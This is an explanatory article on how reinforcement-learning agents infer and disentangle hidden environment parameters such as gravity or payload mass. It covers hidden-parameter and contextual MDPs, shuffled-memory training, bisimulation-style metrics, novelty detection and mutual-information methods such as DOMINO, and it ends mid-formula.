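# Disentangled representations of hidden environment parameters in reinforcement learning, and the recognition of unseen settings

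## What are hidden environment parameters, and what does it mean to disentangle them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The result of an action often depends on quantities the agent never observes, such as the friction of a floor, the mass of a drone's payload, or the strength of gravity in a simulator. Such a quantity is a hidden parameter if it stays fixed for a whole episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. A setting is one combination of values for all the hidden parameters. An agent that infers the setting from experience can adjust to it. If people can also read what the agent has inferred, they may be able to find out what changed when a robot starts to perform badly.

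Disentangling hidden parameters means arranging the inferred information so that different parts represent different factors. Researchers use the term for at least three different achievements, and "recognising an unseen setting" has two meanings.

### A car in a valley

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car in a valley must reach the top of the right-hand hill. Gravity is stronger than the engine even at full throttle, so the car has to climb the opposite slope first to gain momentum. The *state* describes the situation at a given time step, here the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$. The *action* $a$ is one of three choices: accelerate left ($-1$), coast ($0$) or accelerate right ($+1$). The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. In the usual version it is negative until the car arrives, so reaching the top sooner gives a higher total reward. A *policy*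 is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state.

The *dynamics* are the rule by which the next state follows from the present state and action. For the car's velocity the standard rule, leaving aside the speed limit, is

$$v' = v + 0.001\,a - 0.0025\,g\cos(3x),$$

where the multiplier $g$ equals 1 under normal gravity.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes all this as a tuple $\{S, A, T, R, \gamma\}$: the set of states, the set of actions, the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, the reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

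Reale and Russell (2022), in *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*, varied gravity in mountain car, choosing it at random for each episode from 75%, 100% and 125% of the original. If the car is at rest on the left slope, at $x = -0.9$, and coasts, its next velocity is about 0.0017, 0.0023 or 0.0028, depending on $g$. The state and action are the same in all three cases, so position and velocity are no longer enough to predict the next state across episodes.

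### The hidden-parameter MDP

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, gave this situation its formal definition. Their motivating cases are an agent that swings bats of different lengths, handles cups with different amounts of liquid or drives cars with different handling, and for which it would make little sense to start learning afresh each time. A hidden-parameter MDP is a tuple

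$$\{S, A, \Theta, T, R, \gamma, P_\Theta\},$$

with two additions to the ordinary MDP: a set $\Theta$ of possible parameter values and a probability distribution $P_\Theta$ over them. At the start of each instance $b$ of the task, the environment draws a parameter vector $\theta_b$ from $P_\Theta$. Next states then follow $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta_b)$, and $\theta_b$ does not move until the next instance begins. The reward function is the same throughout. In the mountain car example $\theta$ is the single number $g$.

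In the 2016 conference version, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris call the parameters a sufficient statistic for an instance's dynamics, meaning that an agent that knows them needs no further history to predict how the instance will behave. They also assume that the agent knows when a change has occurred, as a batter knows when he has picked up a different bat. This assumption is harmless in a simulator with resets, but it is a strong one for a deployed machine, whose payload can shift without any signal.

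Their learning method shows what the definition buys. It models the change in each state variable $d$ under action $a$ as a weighted sum,

$$s'_d - s_d \approx \sum_k z_{kad}\, w_{kb}\, f_{kad}(s),$$

in which the functions $f$ are common to all instances, the switches $z$ (0 or 1) determine which factors matter for which variable, and only the weights $w_{kb}$ differ from one instance to the next. A new instance therefore requires estimates of a few weights and no new model. On acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent must swing upright by applying torque at the middle joint, this learner came close to optimal performance within 5 episodes. A learner that started from one average model of all the training data took 15. Killian, Daulton and colleagues, in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, later replaced the original statistical machinery,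 based on Gaussian processes, with a Bayesian neural network that scales better.

Researchers have since used the term more loosely. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), for example, treats a teammate's strategy in a cooking game as the hidden parameter. This strategy affects the reward as well as the dynamics, and it may change mid-episode. The narrower original definition is the one that makes inference easy, and comparing it with two related definitions shows why.

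### Contextual and partially observable MDPs

Many papers call the hidden parameter a *context*. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, borrowed the term from research on multi-armed bandits, simpler problems in which an action earns a reward but does not affect what comes next. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device. A contextual MDP maps each context to an MDP, and all these MDPs have the same states and actions. The context may be visible or hidden, and the environment may set it at random, adversarially or in any other way.

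This definition is broad, and other papers have applied it to different kinds of context. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), the agent sees the context before each episode. The examples in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) include video games in which the context is the random seed that generates the level. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) covers contexts that change over time. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) places the hidden-parameter MDP in this family as the case in which the context is latent and fixed for each episode.

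Describing contexts by parameters also usually adds structure that a bare set of contexts lacks. Experience with gravity at 100% and 125% is relevant to gravity at 110%, which lies between them, but level seed 4,012 implies nothing about level seed 4,013. Whether an agent can be expected to cope with a new setting depends heavily on whether the settings are related in this way.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is more general still. The agent's observations only partly reveal the true state, and the hidden part may change at every step, as in a mountain car with a broken speedometer. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out that a hidden-parameter MDP is a POMDP whose hidden state is $\theta$, with two extra assumptions: the problem is an ordinary MDP once $\theta$ is known, and $\theta$ has no dynamics of its own.

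The second assumption simplifies the arithmetic of belief, meaning the probability that the agent assigns to each hidden possibility. In a general POMDP with hidden state $y$, an agent that takes action $a$ and then observes $o$ must update by

$$b_{t+1}(y') \propto \Omega(o \mid y', a) \sum_y \tau(y' \mid y, a)\, b_t(y),$$

where $\Omega$ gives the probability of the observation and $\tau$ the probability that the hidden state has moved from $y$ to $y'$. With a fixed parameter the sum over possible movements drops out:

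$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta).$$

Each transition contributes one factor to a running product. The order of the factors does not matter, and evidence from the first second of an episode is still just as good at the end.

An agent still loses some reward in each new episode until it has identified the context. Hallak and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the reward it forgoes compared with an agent that knows the context from the start. In their framework, regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however good the agent's models have become.

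### How a network comes to infer the parameter

With the equation in hand, gravity is easy to recover from one observed transition:

$$g = \frac{v + 0.001\,a - v'}{0.0025\cos(3x)}.$$

The exception is the valley floor, where $\cos(3x) = 0$. Gravity does not affect the car's velocity there, so the transition contains no information about gravity.

A *world model* is a neural network trained to predict what follows from an action. It learns from recorded trajectories, with a penalty for wrong predictions, and isn't given the equation. Suppose it sees only the current state and action, and the three gravities are equally common. If the penalty is on absolute error, its best guess is the middle outcome, for 100% gravity, which is wrong by a quarter of gravity's normal pull in two episodes out of three. The current state can't reduce this error, but earlier transitions can because they depend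 on $g$. If the network has a memory, training it to predict will therefore push it to store information about gravity. Nobody has to label the episodes or tell the network that gravity varies.

Training pushes a model to store information about a hidden parameter only to the extent that the parameter affects what the model must predict. Reale and Russell compared a world model with memory to one without memory on a simulated drone. When payload mass was hidden, the ratio between the two models' accuracy was 5.25 for vertical velocity and 0.98 for battery level, so memory helped a great deal in predicting velocity but not battery level. When air temperature was hidden, the ratio was 8.26 for battery level and at most 2.71 for any other variable.

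A *latent code* is the vector in which a network stores what it has inferred about the hidden parameters. A *context encoder* is a network that computes this code from a sequence of recent states and actions. It can be a separate component, or the world model's own memory can serve this purpose. In both cases, the entries of the code have no labels such as "gravity", and nothing described so far prevents the network from storing recent velocities in the same code.

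### Three things called disentanglement

A world model's memory holds whatever helps prediction, including both evidence about gravity and traces of where the car was a moment ago. In one sense, disentangling means separating information about the parameters from information about the changing state. If the separation succeeds, a code computed early in an episode can replace one computed late in the same episode, because gravity was the same at both times. Reale and Russell train their world model by enforcing this interchangeability.

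Disentangling can also mean giving each of several hidden parameters its own part of the code. Suppose engine strength $e$ varies along with gravity, and an encoder outputs the two numbers $g + e$ and $g - e$. This code contains no passing state, and anyone who knows the formula can recover both parameters from it. But neither number is gravity, and a change in gravity alone changes both. Theoretical guarantees often allow this kind of mixing. Feng and colleagues, for example, prove that their method can recover hidden factors "up to an invertible transformation", which includes the mixing of $g$ and $e$. Identifiability concerns what unlimited data would determine, and so when observations can determine more than that.

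In an early experiment on cartpole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length. Their method found four factors in all five runs. The first was a baseline common to all instances. The second rose with both mass and length, which they note are multiplied together in many terms of the equations of motion. The third followed mass and was uncorrelated with length. The fourth was less consistent and may have been a correction for nonlinear effects. The factors therefore appear to reflect how the parameters enter the equations, and need not match an engineer's list of physical quantities. Although their title refers to disentanglement, Reale and Russell do not claim this kind of separation. They study one hidden parameter at a time (on the drone, they show the agent the other one) and leave the decoupling of several to future work.

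The remaining meaning concerns the distance between codes. Two codes can be far apart even when the world model makes the same predictions from both, and then the distance between them reflects nothing about the environment. Reale and Russell therefore learn a further mapping into a space where the distance between two codes approximates the average difference between the resulting predictions, over a sample of states and actions. They call this a latent bisimulation metric. Bisimulation is the idea that things count as equivalent when they behave alike.

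A code can have good distances without separating the parameters, and the two aims can conflict. If a heavier payload and weaker rotors had the same effect on a drone's flight, a distance based on behaviour should put them at the same point. That would suit a controller, which needs to predict how the drone will respond, but it would be of little use to a mechanic deciding which part to inspect.

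### Two ways to recognise an unseen setting

An agent that meets a setting absent from training may *estimate* the setting correctly, so that its code and predictions fit the new value. It may also *flag* the setting as new, which is called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. An agent can have either ability without the other.

Suppose two agents are trained on mountain car at 75%, 100% and 125% gravity, then moved to 150%. One has learned the equivalent of the formula for $g$ above, so it correctly computes 1.5 and predicts the car's motion well. But it has kept no record of which values occurred in training, so it does not flag 1.5 as new.

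The other agent maintains a belief over the three gravities it knows. Its velocity readings are noisy, with a standard deviation one quarter of gravity's normal pull at the car's position. After ten readings, it will typically consider 125% gravity about three million times as likely as 100%. The agent is wrong to be nearly certain of 125%, because the belief update compares only the three known gravities, and the true value is not one of them. If the agent also tracks its prediction errors, it will find that the readings differ even from the predictions for 125% gravity, by an average of one standard deviation in the same direction. Over ten readings, an average error this large is more than three times what chance would typically produce. The agent can therefore report that the setting is new, although its best estimate of gravity is still 125%.

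## How can an agent separate hidden parameters from its passing state?

Reale and Russell separate hidden parameters from passing state by using the fact that only the parameters stay fixed for a whole episode. Their method is intended to help people judge when a trained system is fit for use.

### Step 1: a world model with a memory

The starting point is a recurrent neural network, which updates a vector of numbers, its memory, at every time step. Write $m_t$ for the memory after the network has read state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. In outline,

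$$m_t = h(m_{t-1}, s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = f(m_t),$$

where $h$ and $f$ are learned functions and $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. Training adjusts both functions to reduce

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \sum_t \ell(\hat s_{t+1},\, s_{t+1}),$$

with $\ell$ some measure of error, such as the squared difference.

This loss encourages the network to store velocity along with gravity. The function $f$ takes only the memory as input, so the memory must contain the car's current position and velocity. Working out gravity from a transition also requires the velocity before and after it, so the network has to carry the old velocity from one step to the next. As a result, differences in the car's position can place two memories from the same episode far apart, and memories from episodes with different gravity can lie close together because the car was in the same place.

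### Step 2: shuffling the memory in time

Reale and Russell then swap memories around within an episode. At each step the predictor receives a memory from some other step of the same episode, and training demands that it predict just as well:

$$L_{\text{shuffle}} = \sum_t \ell\big(f(s_t, a_t, m_{\sigma(t)}),\; s_{t+1}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a random reordering of the time steps.

Suppose the memory at step 20 encodes a gravity of 125% and a velocity of 0.01, and the shuffle moves it to step 60, where the velocity is $-0.03$. A predictor that relies on the stored velocity will be wrong by 0.04, which is sixteen times the strongest pull that normal gravity exerts in one step. The shuffle doesn't affect a predictor that takes only gravity from the memory. Over many episodes, the predictor therefore learns to use the memory only for gravity, and storing the velocity there no longer improves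 its predictions.

The predictor in this formula also receives $s_t$ and $a_t$ directly, which it did not in step 1. It needs them because the shuffle can pair a memory from step 20 with a prediction at step 60, and that memory doesn't contain the car's position at step 60. This direct input, called a skip connection because it bypasses the memory, is enough if $s_t$ is the complete state. But if the speedometer is broken, the predictor has to work out the current velocity from recent positions, which requires an unshuffled memory. The alternative is to split the memory in two and shuffle only one part. However, if the unshuffled part is large enough to encode gravity as well, the network can predict well and leave the shuffled part empty.

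The shuffle penalises the use of transient information but doesn't necessarily remove it from the memory. The old velocity that the network carries over to compute gravity may remain there, and the predictor learns to ignore it. A shortcut is also possible, because a memory taken from later in the episode was computed after the transition that the predictor must predict. A very large memory could store the whole episode, which would let the predictor look up the answer. With a memory of modest size, storing gravity takes much less capacity.

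Memories can be interchangeable only once the agent has gathered enough evidence. A memory from the second step is based on one transition, and if the car was at the valley floor then, that transition contained no evidence about gravity. Training cannot make this memory as useful as one from step 100. Requiring interchangeability also discourages the agent from recording how certain its estimate is, because certainty should grow during the episode even though gravity does not change.

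### Other ways to get a constant code

One can also build time-invariance into the encoder. *Context is Everything* (2022) describes a method that draws transitions at random from the current environment, encodes each one separately and averages the results. Because the average ignores order, the code cannot depend on which transition came last. *Modulated Neural ODEs* (2023), a paper on continuous-time models of motion, also uses an average over time to get a code for whatever stays fixed in a sequence.

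In mountain car, a plain average gives a transition at the valley floor as much weight as one on the slope, although only the slope transition is informative about gravity. *Context is Everything* acknowledges this problem and considers attention, which lets the network learn how much weight to give each transition. In principle, a recurrent memory avoids this problem because it can learn to leave its estimate unchanged when a transition adds no information.

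Guo, Gong and Tao (2022), in *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem as Reale and Russell, which is that codes extracted from recent transitions contain much that is unrelated to the dynamics. They tackle it more directly, by training a small extra network to judge whether two codes come from the same trajectory. This training pulls codes from the same trajectory together and pushes codes from different trajectories apart.

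Pushing apart the codes of different episodes creates a problem, because two episodes may well have the same gravity. Guo and colleagues have no labels showing which episodes share an environment, so they estimate this from the world model's predictions. If two codes lead to similar predictions, the training treats them as probably coming from the same environment and pulls them together too. With this correction, their method performed about as well as a version that received the true environment labels. Shuffling doesn't need the correction because it doesn't push codes apart. Under shuffling, two codes differ in a way that matters to the predictor only if the difference helps prediction.

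Later evidence also supports using prediction as the training signal. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a context encoder trained for consistency between successive latent states separated the factors of variation better, averaged over six random seeds, than encoders trained by reconstruction or auto-regression. Contrastive training, which pushes codes from different tasks apart, made the tasks easier to distinguish. Codes can distinguish tasks without separating the factors well, as when codes for 75%, 100% and 125% gravity form three perfectly distinct clusters but 100% does not lie between the other two.

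### Step 3: a distance between memories

After the shuffle, the memory may still contain residue, and its coordinates are arbitrary. Reale and Russell deal with both problems by comparing what two memories *do*. They feed the same state and action to the predictor twice, once with each memory, and average the difference between the predictions over a sample of states and actions:

$$d(m, m') = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\,\big\| f(s,a,m) - f(s,a,m') \big\|.$$

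Residue that the predictor does not use has no effect on $d$. The skip connection is essential here too, because it lets the state stay the same while the memory changes.

A further network $\phi$ then maps each memory to a point, and training makes ordinary distances between points match $d$:

$$L_{\text{metric}} = \mathbb{E}_{m,m'}\Big(\big\|\phi(m)-\phi(m')\big\| - d(m,m')\Big)^2 .$$

Without $\phi$, one would have to compute $d$ from scratch for every pair of trajectories. The mapping also gives each trajectory a position that people can plot.

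In mountain car, if the predictor has learned the equation exactly, memories for gravities $g$ and $g'$ produce velocity predictions that differ by $0.0025\,|g-g'|\,|\cos(3x)|$. For positions spread evenly along the track, $|\cos(3x)|$ averages about 0.64. Counting velocity alone, the distance is then about 0.0004 between 75% and 100% gravity, the same between 100% and 125%, and twice that between 75% and 125%. The three gravities therefore lie at equal intervals on a line, and 110% would fall on the same line between 100% and 125%.

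The result also depends heavily on which states are sampled. If most were near the valley floor, it would be nearly the same for all three gravities. Guo and colleagues use almost the same average and call it by a term from causal inference, the controlled direct effect, because it measures how the prediction changes when only the code changes and the state and action stay fixed. They considered sampling states and actions uniformly but took them from recorded data, because the world model's predictions may be inaccurate for inputs unlike its training data.

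The choice of units also affects $d$. Suppose a drone's state includes its height in metres and its battery charge. If the charge is a fraction between 0 and 1, a parameter that mainly affects the battery will barely change $d$. If the charge is a percentage, it contributes a hundred times as much and may outweigh everything else. Guo and colleagues divide their distance by its variance over a batch of data, which makes distances comparable across tasks but does not change how much the battery counts relative to height. Changing that would require rescaling each state variable separately, for instance by its typical change in one step.

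### How far is this a bisimulation metric?

Reale and Russell's metric is named after bisimulation, an idea that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces to work by Milner and Park on concurrent programs around 1980. Two states of an MDP are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Because this relation is all-or-nothing, the slightest error in an estimated probability can make two bisimilar states no longer count as bisimilar. Researchers therefore replaced it with a distance, which *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) constructs to be zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

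Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021), give the standard form as

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,|R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + c\,W_d\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big],$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If each action has a single certain outcome, it is simply the distance between the two next states. The symbol $d$ occurs on both sides, and this is what gives the definition its reach. Two states are far apart if their rewards differ now, or if they lead to states that are far apart. A difference in reward fifty steps ahead therefore still counts, though with less weight. In a related version that follows one fixed policy, the distance between two states is an upper limit on the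 difference in the total discounted reward to expect from them.

Unlike this distance, Reale and Russell's compares memories rather than states, and averages over situations rather than taking the worst action. More importantly, it leaves out reward and covers only one step. It can therefore miss differences that matter to the agent, as a simple calculation on mountain car shows. At 50% gravity, a car at rest on the valley floor can drive straight up to the goal at full throttle. At 60%, it stalls on the way and has to rock back and forth first, so the agent needs a different solution. Yet the one-step distance between 50% and 60% is the same as between 100% and 110%, where the agent has to rock in both cases.

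One-step distances are not irrelevant to long-run success, however. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, had already defined a reward-free, one-step distance between two parameter values:

$$d(\theta_i,\theta_j) = \max_{s,a} W\big(T_{\theta_i}(s,a),\,T_{\theta_j}(s,a)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that when an agent takes a policy learned under one value of the hidden parameter into an environment with another, the upper bound on its loss grows in proportion to the distance between the two values. The guarantee is loose because, with a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the distance by about 50 times the maximum reward. It also relies on the maximum over all states and actions, which nobody can compute in a large problem, so in practice Zhang and colleagues take an average as well.

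Zhang and colleagues' learning method needs a label that identifies the environment behind each piece of training data. Reale and Russell need to know only where one episode ends and the next begins, so their method can be used on unannotated recordings. Zhang and colleagues did, however, test whether the distance term in training helps with control. Without it, their world model adapted much more slowly to a new environment. This is some evidence that arranging codes by behaviour helps the agent as well as the people who study it.

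The look-ahead term in the recursive definition distinguishes states only when combined with the reward term. Without the reward term, a state distance of zero everywhere is the only bounded solution, because $c$ is below 1. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a more general result, that the largest possible distance is proportional to the range of the rewards. They also found that, in practice, learned metrics can collapse to a single point when rewards are rare. Reale and Russell avoid this collapse without using reward, by measuring the difference between next states in the state's own units instead of by $d$. As a result, their distance depends on those units and has a short horizon.

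### The experiments

Reale and Russell tested the method on four hidden parameters in three simulated environments. In mountain car, they varied gravity across the three levels described earlier. In pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, they set the motors' torque to 50%, 75% or 100% of normal. In the drone simulation, they varied either the mass of the payload or the air temperature.

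They trained on 5,000 unlabeled trajectories, used 30 more with known parameter values as reference points, and tested on another 100. They estimated each test trajectory's parameter value by copying the label of the nearest reference trajectory. They compared these estimates across three representations, one from each step: the memory of an ordinary world model, the memory after shuffled training, and the learned metric space.

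The nearest-neighbour readout is a sensible and demanding choice. A trained probe could recover gravity from an ordinary memory even if gravity accounted for only a small part of the variation, because the probe would learn which directions to disregard. A nearest-neighbour rule can't learn this, so with only 30 reference points it will succeed only if trajectories lie close together because they share a parameter value. Reale and Russell conclude that distances in their final space relate trajectories meaningfully. With 100 test trajectories, an accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so small differences between representations mean little.

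The accuracy ratios between world models with and without memory show which state variables a hidden parameter affects. The most informative entries for the drone are these:

| Hidden parameter | State variable | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Payload mass | Vertical velocity | 5.25 |
| Payload mass | Vertical position | 4.82 |
| Payload mass | Battery level | 0.98 |
| Air temperature | Battery level | 8.26 |
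| Air temperature | Highest of all other variables | 2.71 |

These ratios have an advantage over the distance $d$ because each compares two errors in the same variable, so the units cancel. They fit what an engineer would expect of a heavier load and of a battery at a different temperature. The paper's text also singles out pitch, the drone's forward or backward tilt, as an affected variable, but its ratio in the table is only 2.16. Memory helped predict pitch far less than it helped predict vertical motion and battery level, so the text gives pitch more prominence than the numbers justify.

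A low ratio is harder to interpret than a high one, because the ratio measures what memory adds to the visible inputs, which may be less than the parameter's full effect. Payload mass, for example, had no apparent effect on the battery, although a heavier drone has to work harder to stay up. A likely explanation is that the battery's drain depends on the motor commands, which both models see. If so, payload affects the battery only through the commands, and a memory of the payload adds nothing. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) makes a similar point more generally. In one of its examples, a hidden wind pushes an agent towards one wall of a grid, so the agent's position reveals the wind. A model without memory can then do nearly as well as one with memory, even though the wind affects every move.

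Reale and Russell hid only one parameter at a time, so they could not find out whether a change in payload and a change in temperature would move a trajectory in distinguishable directions. They ran all their tests in simulation, and none used values outside the training range, such as 150% gravity in mountain car. The readout could not have returned such a value, because a nearest-neighbour rule can return only labels found among the reference points.

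### Later work on behavioural distances

*Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Qian, 2025) restores some of what Reale and Russell left out. It measures the distance between two tasks by the differences in predicted next states and predicted reward, plus a term involving an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one state to the next. The inverse model helps the code retain what the agent can control. Like Reale and Russell's method, this one uses no task labels. Zhang and Qian found it unwise to rely on this code alone, since it captures what tasks have in common and may omit details of the current one. Their policy therefore also receives a second code, trained to reconstruct the agent's actual experience.

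*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with how the conventional bisimulation metric uses reward. The metric fixes in advance the weight of reward differences relative to next-state differences, although the right balance varies between tasks and stages of training. Its definition of the reward difference is also too imprecise to tell certain situations apart. The paper's revised metric adapts the balance during training.

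*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) uses bisimulation for what looks like the opposite purpose. It works with world models that take camera images and predict an encoded version of the next image. Such models tend to rely on "slow features", such as the background, which are easy to predict because they hardly change. If the background is different at test time, planning gets worse. *JEPA-Bisim* adds an encoder that places two images close together if similar transitions follow from them, whatever their backgrounds. Like Reale and Russell's method, it leaves out the reward.

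Reale and Russell want to keep hidden parameters, which are as slow as features can be. Gravity and wallpaper both stay the same for the whole episode, so an agent can't tell them apart by constancy alone. It can tell them apart by their effect on the next state, because gravity affects where the car goes and wallpaper doesn't. In that sense, the two methods apply the same criterion to different material. But Toso and colleagues kept the dynamics identical in all their tests and varied only the camera images. Their tests provide evidence that the encoder drops irrelevant constants, but don't show whether it would keep a relevant one.

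The evidence on dropping them is fairly good. In a maze task, changes of background and moving distractors cut the unmodified model's success rate by an average of 21.5% relative to its original 80%. The new model's rate rose by 3.1% from its original 78%, but this is no real gain with only 50 episodes per condition. In a pushing task with little training data, the unmodified model's rate fell by an average of 47.6% and the new model's by 7.8%. The new model was more robust there but less successful on the original background, where it succeeded in 36% of episodes, against 48% for the unmodified one. Without reward, the training objective can also be satisfied by mapping every image to the same point, so Toso and colleagues had to add a term that keeps the codes spread out to prevent this collapse.

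### When the parameter does not stay fixed

Reale and Russell's second step depends on the parameter staying constant within an episode. If a drone drops half its payload mid-flight, its memory should differ before and after the drop, but shuffled training would penalise the predictor for relying on that difference. If such flights were common in the training data, the method would treat payload mass partly as passing state and tend to remove it from the memory.

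*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of context. Allogenic context comes from outside the agent and is roughly constant, apart from rare abrupt shifts. Autogenic context changes because of the agent's own actions, as when an aircraft gets lighter by burning fuel. The paper calls for methods that represent several timescales at once or detect when the context changes. A split memory is a small step in this direction, but it has only two speeds, and a slowly falling fuel load fits neither.

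Varying a parameter during an episode may even be useful in training. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) proposes training with drifts, jumps and periodic sweeps in the parameter, then testing the resulting policies under fixed values. It argues that fixing the value for each episode discards information about how behaviour changes as the parameter moves. Shuffled training could not use such episodes unchanged. The shuffling would have to be restricted to stretches in which the parameter barely changes, and a person or a change detector would have to find those stretches first.

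## How can several hidden parameters be separated from one another?

Suppose the mountain car's engine strength $e$ varies along with gravity, so that

$$v' = v + 0.001\,e\,a - 0.0025\,g\cos(3x).$$

A network can predict the car's motion perfectly from $g$ and $e$, and equally well from the mixture of $g+e$ and $g-e$ described earlier. The same holds for any code. If a context encoder $E$ produces the code $z$ and a predictor $f$ uses it, take any invertible function $A$ and define

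$$\tilde E = A\circ E, \qquad \tilde f(s,a,u) = f\big(s,a,A^{-1}(u)\big).$$

The new pair makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, so both have the same prediction loss. If $A$ is linear, the mixed version doesn't need a bigger network, because the predictor's first layer already multiplies the code by a weight matrix. Training can find weights that undo the mixture as easily as any others.

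Reale and Russell's training steps leave most of this freedom intact. Shuffling favours a code that stays constant within an episode, but $g+e$ is as constant as $g$. Their metric space fixes the distances between codes, but rotating the whole space preserves those distances, so gravity can still be spread across several coordinates. To give each parameter its own coordinate, a method needs more information about which factors to separate.

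### Separation by design

Early methods built the separation into the model. *Disentangled Skill Embeddings for Reinforcement Learning* (Petangoda, Pascual-Díaz et al., 2019) trained one policy on nine versions of cartpole, which combined three cart masses with three target positions for balancing the pole. The method learns a distribution over a vector $z$ for each mass and over a vector $g$ for each target position. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z, g)$ receives one sample of each. Because a given mass has the same distribution over $z$ whatever the target, $z$ can't carry information about the target. The policy learned all nine tasks at about the same rate.

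This guarantee requires labels that identify each training task's dynamics and goal by number. It also covers only the separation of dynamics from goals. If pole length varied as well as cart mass, both would fall under the same dynamics index and share the vector $z$, and nothing would separate them within it.

The original hidden-parameter MDP uses the same reward function for all tasks. In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) let the hidden parameters change the reward as well as the dynamics, and added latent variables to a world model to capture them. In one variant, they used separate latent variables for different sources of variation, such as properties of the agent, features of the environment, and goals. This separates only groups of parameters, so gravity and friction would still be in the same group.

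### Actions that expose one parameter at a time

An agent can also separate parameters by choosing suitable actions. If the mountain car coasts from rest on a slope, $a=0$, so the engine term vanishes and the next velocity depends on gravity alone. If it accelerates at the valley floor, where $\cos(3x)=0$, the gravity term vanishes and the change in velocity depends on the engine alone. Each experiment yields a number that depends on only one of the two parameters, and neither requires labels.

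In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find such experiments by themselves. They used an intrinsic reward, computed by the training procedure rather than supplied by the task, to favour action sequences whose outcomes let the agent sort environments into categories. For example, agents learned to lift blocks, which let them sort the blocks by weight. The agents inferred the factors hierarchically and stored each one as a binary value, such as heavy or light. Sontakke and colleagues report that this took about 2.5 times less data than conventional supervised planners needed, and that knowing the factors helped the agents with more complex tasks.

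A binary code can't represent a block of medium weight, so it is too coarse to estimate a payload. The approach also requires an agent that is free to experiment. A drone in the middle of a delivery may be unable to perform a test manoeuvre, and one can't be added to a recorded flight. There may be no manoeuvre that isolates some parameters, either because they always appear in the equations as a product or because they act only together.

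### InfoNCE and its ceiling

*Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) introduces DOMINO, a method that adds terms to the training loss without changing the agent's actions. DOMINO produces several context vectors and trains each to share information with the trajectory but not with the other vectors.

The *mutual information* between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A parameter with 16 equally likely values, for instance, takes 4 bits to specify, so a code that determines it shares 4 bits with it. A network can't easily compute the mutual information between a code and a trajectory, but it can estimate it from a matching task. The network receives a context vector $c$ and $K$ trajectories, of which only $\tau_1$ comes from the same setting as $c$.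 It gives each trajectory a similarity score $\psi$, and the estimate, called InfoNCE, is

$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\psi(c,\tau_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\psi(c,\tau_k)}}\right].$$

On average, this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, so raising it shows that the code and the trajectory share at least that much information. But the numerator is one of the $K$ positive terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the estimate can't exceed $\log K$, however much information the code contains.

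If gravity and engine strength each have 16 equally likely values, there are 256 settings, which take 8 bits to identify. With 64 trajectories, the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. In practice, this weakens the training signal before the code is complete. Suppose the encoder has lost one of the 8 bits, so that it confuses each setting with one other, and the 63 wrong trajectories come at random from the other 255 settings. That other setting is among the candidates only about a quarter of the time, so recovering the missing bit would raise the score by only about a quarter of a bit.

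If one context vector encodes gravity and another encodes engine strength, each term has to measure only 4 bits, well below the ceiling of 6, and 16 trajectories would be enough. Mu and colleagues state the general result that, with $N$ independent context vectors, the smallest number of samples at which the bound can be tight falls from $e^{I}$ to $e^{I/N}$, where $I$ is the total mutual information in nats.

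### DOMINO's training and results

DOMINO trains its encoder to predict the next states and, at the same time, to maximise

$$\sum_i I_{\text{NCE}}(c_i;\mathcal{T}) \;-\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_{\text{NCE}}(c_i;c_j),$$

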